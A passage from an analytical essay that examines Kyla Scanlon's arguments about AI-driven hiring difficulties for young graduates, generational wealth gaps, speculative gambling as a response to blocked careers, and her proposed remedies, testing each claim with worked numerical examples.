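Zero-sum thinking is accurate about these 500 jobs, because each person hired leaves one fewer opening for the others, but it is mistaken about the economy as a whole, where the number of openings can grow. A graduate who spends a year applying for jobs could easily assume the whole economy works the same way, so Scanlon's account of how the belief spreads is plausible. She describes how people might lose faith in effort, but doesn't measure how many have.

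The lottery comparison fits best when employers can't tell applicants apart. If they could always identify the best 500, the extra applications would waste time, but ability and effort would still decide who got hired. AI makes the best applicants harder to identify, because once everybody can produce a polished cover letter, employers can learn little from it about who wrote it. City Journal makes this argument and adds that AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they aren't serious about filling. If employers in the example advertised another 250 such jobs, a third of all applications could go to jobs that nobody would get.

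The volume of applications also changes how employers choose. At three minutes each, reading 40 applications takes two hours and reading 400 takes twenty, so a busy manager will use software to cut the pile or stop reading early. Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring-software company Greenhouse, described an "AI doom loop" to Fortune (2026), in which applicants pay for tools that apply to every job they can find and employers use AI to filter them out. Chait sells software to employers with this problem, but his description fits the incentives in the example. If the filters are crude enough, some suitable people will miss out and some posts may stay empty, in which case the search process does reduce hiring.

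Matt Darling, who writes about labour markets, reaches a similar view in *The Tinder-ization of the job market* (2026). He thinks a widely shared count of 55,000 AI-related layoffs in 2025 is far too small to explain much, since employers nationwide regularly lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. He looks for AI's effect in the hiring rate and argues that AI has made finding a job like using a dating app. Scanlon made the same comparison eight months earlier, but she blames AI less than he does and treats job search as part of a "casino economy" that also includes speculative trading.

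The hiring rate falls when employers advertise fewer jobs, but also when they advertise as many as before and fill them more slowly. So we can't tell from the hiring rate alone whether jobs are scarce or the search process is bad. If hiring fell while vacancies held steady, that would suggest a problem with the search process, unless many of the vacancies were never real.

### Scanlon's advice to job seekers

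Scanlon's advice in her Hello Monday conversation suits a market in which employers learn little from online applications. According to LinkedIn, she recommends using human networks, "building in public", and choosing a safe first job while developing skills on the side. Building in public means publishing work as it develops, so that employers can see what a person can do. A colleague's recommendation or working software is harder to fake than a cover letter.

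*LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is ‘frozen’* (Royle, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, also recommends networking in what he calls a "frozen" job market. His company runs a networking site, so he would likely recommend it in any market, but the advice is probably right for an individual.

The advice to build contacts works less well if everyone follows it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 job seekers have good contacts, and 80 of them get jobs. The other 900 compete for the remaining 420 openings, and their chance of finding work falls from 50% to about 47%. If all 1,000 acquire equally good contacts, everyone's chance is 50% again.

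Contacts are also unequally shared, and they most help people whose families or universities already know employers. Scanlon got her first break through a process designed to ignore such advantages.

Some of the advice could help people besides the person who takes it. Referrals may let an employer fill a post it would otherwise have left empty. Someone who builds a useful program has also learned something, even if nobody hires her for it. A safe first job provides income and perhaps some training, but graduates can choose one only if they are offered one. Gaines also interviewed Jacqueline Kline, who networked, completed several internships and began applying before she finished her master's degree. By August 2026 she had applied to more than 500 entry-level jobs and was still looking.

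## What a missing first job does to economic mobility

A graduate who spends a year looking for a first job loses a year's pay, but Scanlon worries more about what the job was supposed to lead to. *Gen Z and the End of Predictable Progress* describes how many baby boomers (people born from 1946 to 1964) built wealth by moving up in a career, buying a home that gained value and saving for retirement. A degree brought a mostly predictable return. Scanlon uses "predictable progress" to mean the expectation that education and steady work will lead to a home and savings.

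She adds that this was hard even then and never worked for everyone. By her figures, 43% of boomers have no retirement savings. Things settled down for that generation after the inflation of the 1970s and the high interest rates of the 1980s, and she concedes that the same may happen for younger people, although her essay has "the end" in its title.

All three parts depend on starting work. Promotion requires experience, and mortgage lenders want a steady income. The effect on retirement savings is the easiest to calculate. Suppose one graduate saves $3,000 a year from age 23 and another starts at 25, and both earn 5% a year after inflation until they are 65. The late starter contributes only $6,000 less but ends up with about $45,000 less, out of roughly $426,000. She could make up the difference by saving an extra $360 a year from 25 onwards. So a late start alone does limited damage, much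 less than a career that stays worse paid.

Scanlon treats AI as one of several things that make progress less predictable. AI makes careers uncertain, while the cost of education has soared and housing has become an investment that owners protect by opposing new building. People who distrust institutions also have less reason to wait for a reward. More junior hiring would fix only some of these problems, since a graduate with a good job may still be unable to afford a home.

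### Are young people falling behind?

Several of the essay's wealth figures compare today's young people with today's old people. Scanlon cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that Millennials (born from about 1981 to 1996) and Gen Z (born from about 1997 to 2012) own 71% less wealth than they would if their share of wealth matched their share of the population, so a group making up 40% of the population would own about 12% of the wealth. But people in their twenties have always owned less than people in their sixties, who have had forty more years to save, so the figure would look bad even if predictable progress were working perfectly.

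Her figure for homes has the same problem. She writes that boomers own 38% of homes while making up just over 20% of the population, but the population includes children, who don't buy homes, and boomers are closer to a quarter of adults.

Comparisons at the same age are more useful, and they mostly support her. She cites a Berkeley study which found that Millennials and Gen Z have lower homeownership rates than earlier generations had at the same ages, and an estimate that the average Gen Z worker needs 14 years to save a down payment, twice as long as boomers needed. The investment blog Epsilon Theory compares each generation's share of the value of American real estate in the year its youngest members turned 25. Boomers held 33% in 1989, Generation X held 17% in 2005 and Millennials held 13% in 2020. The boomers' share is larger partly because their generation covers 19 years of births,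 while the others cover about 16. Adjusting for this lowers their share to about 28%, which is still more than twice the Millennial share.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Fortune's *Gen Z is poised to be wealthier than millennials* (2026) has a hopeful title, though it describes widespread anxiety about jobs and housing among students at Michigan State University. In a U.S. Bank survey of 5,000 adults, Gen Z respondents had started building wealth at 19 on average, compared with 25 for Millennials, according to Cameron's *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*. This comparison is misleading because the oldest members of Gen Z are only 29, so anyone who starts at 35 can't yet be in the average.

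People's expectations are worse than either set of figures suggests. Scanlon cites the Harvard Youth Poll, in which only 30% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought they would be better off than their parents. A survey by the pension company TIAA found that 51% of Gen Z saw AI at work as a threat to their retirement plans, against 40% of all respondents. Both polls measure confidence, and actual economic mobility could be better or worse than people expect.

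### The barbell

Scanlon argues that young people respond to this uncertainty by moving to one of two extremes. "Safety seekers" skip college debt, learn a trade and take steady work. "Digital gamblers" bet on cryptocurrency, AI start-ups or becoming famous online. She calls this a version of the writer Nassim Taleb's barbell strategy and says both choices are rational.

Taleb's version is rational because the same person holds both the safe end and the risky end. An investor who keeps 90% of her money in government bonds and puts 10% into very risky bets can lose at most that 10% on the bets. In Scanlon's version, different people hold the two ends. A digital gambler has no bonds to fall back on and can lose everything, so Taleb's argument doesn't show that his bets are sensible. Scanlon notes the difference but doesn't say how much it weakens the comparison.

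She also admits that "the middle path still exists" and that she is leaving out nuance to make a point. She writes that many people still take the traditional road and are right to do so, but she does not estimate how many young people have left it.

The one figure Scanlon gives for digital gamblers is weak evidence of a Gen Z pattern. She writes that 17% of crypto buyers are Gen Z and 76% are Millennials. Some of Gen Z were still children in early 2025, but even counting only adults, there were nearly three times as many Millennial buyers per birth year. Most Millennials had been working for years by then, so a missing first job can't have drawn them to crypto.

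The sums may also be small. According to a summary of The Prof G Pod's *Why Young Americans Feel Stuck in Today's Economy* (2026), an episode with Scanlon as a guest, the average young investor has under $250 on platforms like Robinhood, and crypto makes up 30% of the average young person's portfolio. These figures suggest about $75 in crypto, which is hardly "gambling everything", though some people will have far more or hold it elsewhere.

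Evidence that Scanlon cites in 2026 also counts against the other end of the barbell. In *Is AI Going to Destroy Our Lives or Not?*, she reports research by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, which found that students were moving towards degrees exposed to AI. These students are not turning to the trades or betting on internet fame. Scanlon thinks the shift is partly momentum, because the best-paid careers, such as finance and engineering, tend to be the most exposed.

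### From blocked careers to speculation

Scanlon developed the idea in "How AI, Healthcare, and Labubu Became the American Economy", published in August 2025. (Labubu is a collectible toy.) The subtitle introduces "aspirational displacement", which the summary of The Prof G Pod describes as young people shifting their spending from traditional goals like homeownership to affordable luxuries, pets and experiences. This could help explain why shops do well while people feel bad about the economy, since someone who has given up on a $40,000 down payment can spend that money on smaller things like concert tickets.

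The essay applies a similar argument to memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. *The Meme Economy Timing Signal* (Zeigler, 2025) quotes its claim that memecoins and mystery boxes let people "feel they are participating in the boom". Scanlon connects this to jobs by pointing out that 75% of new jobs are in healthcare and social assistance, which she calls a "maintenance economy" for an ageing population. That figure describes where employment is growing, but graduates also fill jobs that other people leave, so an industry that isn't growing may still hire many of them.

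By December 2025, she was describing a "casino economy". In *No one is happy in the casino economy*, a repost of her essay "Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy", Scanlon (2025) argues that gambling seems rational when the job market is weak, people can't move up and wealth collects at the top. She thinks people under financial pressure reason less clearly, which makes them easier to exploit, and the money they lose adds to the pressure.

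Whether a bet is rational depends on what else the person could do. Suppose someone has $2,000 and needs $40,000 for a home. A bet with a 4% chance of turning the $2,000 into $40,000 returns $1,600 on average, so it is a bad investment. But if she has no other way of ever getting a home, a 4% chance is better than none. If she can save $3,000 a year, she will have the money in under 13 years without the bet, and losing the bet would delay her by eight months. Scanlon estimates that saving for a down payment takes 14 years, which is very slow but still possible. This reasoning also can't justify a $20 bet on a football match, because the winnings wouldn't be enough to buy a home.

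In her 2026 essay, Scanlon cites a Wall Street Journal finding that 70% of bettors on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, had lost money overall.

### Would people be gambling anyway?

Scanlon's own work contains a rival explanation, that gambling has become much easier. In *Gamblemerica*, her June 2025 conversation with the historian Jon Cohen, she notes that sports betting was illegal in most states until about seven years earlier. In the December essay, she adds that living near a casino makes people more likely to become problem gamblers, and that everyone now has a casino on their phone.

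Companies also design the apps to keep people betting. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) describes cursory age checks, endless menus of bets and notifications timed to bring back lapsed users. 404 Media's *How the world became a casino* draws on anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's research in Las Vegas to trace these methods to slot machines, and finds the same approach in trading apps and prediction markets.

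Clinical research also supports this explanation. The New York Times (2026) reports that Lia Nower and her colleagues divide problem gamblers into three types. People in the largest group have no other significant emotional problems and start because gambling is common around them. This shows that people can develop a gambling problem without first being in despair, though it doesn't rule out blocked careers as a cause, since someone with no emotional problems may still be out of work.

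The best evidence for Scanlon's explanation concerns housing. *The housing crisis is also a crisis of hopelessness* (Ma, 2025) reports that young people who give up on owning a home work less, spend more and make riskier investments. That is close to what Scanlon describes, although these people lost hope over housing, and many of them presumably have jobs.

Zeigler sees further support in the timing of media stories. He counted them and says that stories about young Americans being shut out reliably come before stories about a "degenerate economy" of reckless speculation. But in his example, the speculation stories peaked in 2021 and the exclusion stories came in 2024, the reverse of the order he claims. He is also measuring what journalists write about, which may differ from what young people do.

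The 2021 peak also fits Scanlon's argument poorly. Many employers hired more people than they needed that year, so if blocked careers were the main cause of speculation, there should have been little of it. Easy access probably explains most of the growth in betting, while blocked careers and expensive housing may help to explain who bets at the longest odds. States legalised sports betting at different times, which would allow a good test. If Scanlon is right, betting should have grown more after legalisation in places where young people were struggling to find work.

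### What a bad start costs

Economists have measured the cost of starting work in a bad job market by comparing people who graduated in recessions with people who graduated in better years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz studied male college graduates in Canada. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by about five percentage points, cut graduates' earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. For someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 a year, that adds up to roughly $22,000 over the decade.

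Lisa Kahn found larger and longer-lasting losses in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010), which followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered their starting wages by 6 to 7%, and they were still earning about 2.5% less after fifteen years.

It isn't obvious how far these results apply to a slump confined mostly to first jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6 percentage points higher than in March 2019. For an increase of that size, the Canadian result implies an initial loss of about 3%, and Kahn's implies about 10%. These figures are only a rough guide, because both studies used unemployment in the wider economy. With national unemployment at 4.2%, today's slump would barely show up in that measure.

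Many of the Canadian graduates began at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones. People change jobs less in a low-hire, low-fire market, so graduates who start badly now may take longer to catch up, even if their initial loss is smaller. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior jobs, they also can't count on hiring to recover as it does after a recession. But they face less competition from experienced workers who have just been laid off.

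Scanlon uses a different study, published by Goldman Sachs economists in April 2026, which followed workers who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology. Ten years later, their earnings were nearly 10 percentage points behind those of people who had never been displaced, and they were slower to buy homes and form households. Their earnings were also 5 points behind those of people who had lost jobs in more stable occupations, so about half of the gap seems to come from losing a job of any kind. Unlike these workers, a graduate who can't find a first job has no old salary or specialised experience to lose, but she also has no work history to show an employer.

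Scanlon thinks people now get careers, homes and families about five years later than they used to. She partly blames AI, along with later retirement, the pandemic and housing costs. Derek Thompson, a journalist who calls this the "Peter Pan economy", lists similar causes, including a "Boomer Bottleneck" of older workers who stay in their jobs.

A shortage of first jobs probably makes family background matter more. A graduate whose parents pay her rent can turn down a dead-end job and keep looking, but one who has to support herself may be stuck in it. A delay need not reduce mobility if everyone eventually catches up, but in the Canadian study, some of the less advantaged graduates never fully recovered, while the more advantaged moved to better employers quickly.

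### The remedies Scanlon favours

In the December 2025 essay, Scanlon proposes making basic services affordable, restricting businesses that profit from confusion, and making sure ordinary people benefit from AI.

Scanlon's argument about services relies on Baumol's cost disease. If software firms become more productive, they can pay their staff more. A nursery worker still looks after about the same number of children, but the nursery has to raise her pay or lose her to better-paid work, so its fees go up. The same thing happens in healthcare and education. Scanlon points out that governments used to soften this with public schools and cheap state universities, and she wants them to make such services affordable again, though taxpayers would still bear the cost. The remedy is a poor fit for housing, which she includes in the same group, because helping buyers when homes are scarce mostly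 pushes up prices. Her earlier complaint about people who block new building is more relevant to that shortage.

Scanlon would ban prediction markets on elections and regulate digital casinos the way governments already regulate physical ones. This is probably her strongest proposal, because it would reduce losses whether people gamble out of despair or because the app is on their phone. Some gamblers would move to unregulated sites, where AIBM says age checks are close to nonexistent.

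Scanlon wants people to see gains from AI, such as cheaper goods, more free time and diagnostic tools that cut healthcare costs. In August 2025 she published "AI That Works for Workers", the results of a preliminary survey about how people feel about AI at work. The respondents chose to take part, and many were her readers, so the survey can't show what workers in general think. It is also a poor way to learn about people who haven't entered the workplace.

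None of these policies gives a firm much reason to take on a trainee. A subsidy for work that people can learn from, as in the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, would provide that reason more directly. Scanlon's own advice on training is for job seekers. In her 2026 essay she tells graduates to "pick the manager, not the company", because many firms have gutted their training programmes and a good boss may be the only teacher a junior gets. She also tells them to become "AI native, not AI proof", for instance by learning to automate tasks for companies outside the technology industry.
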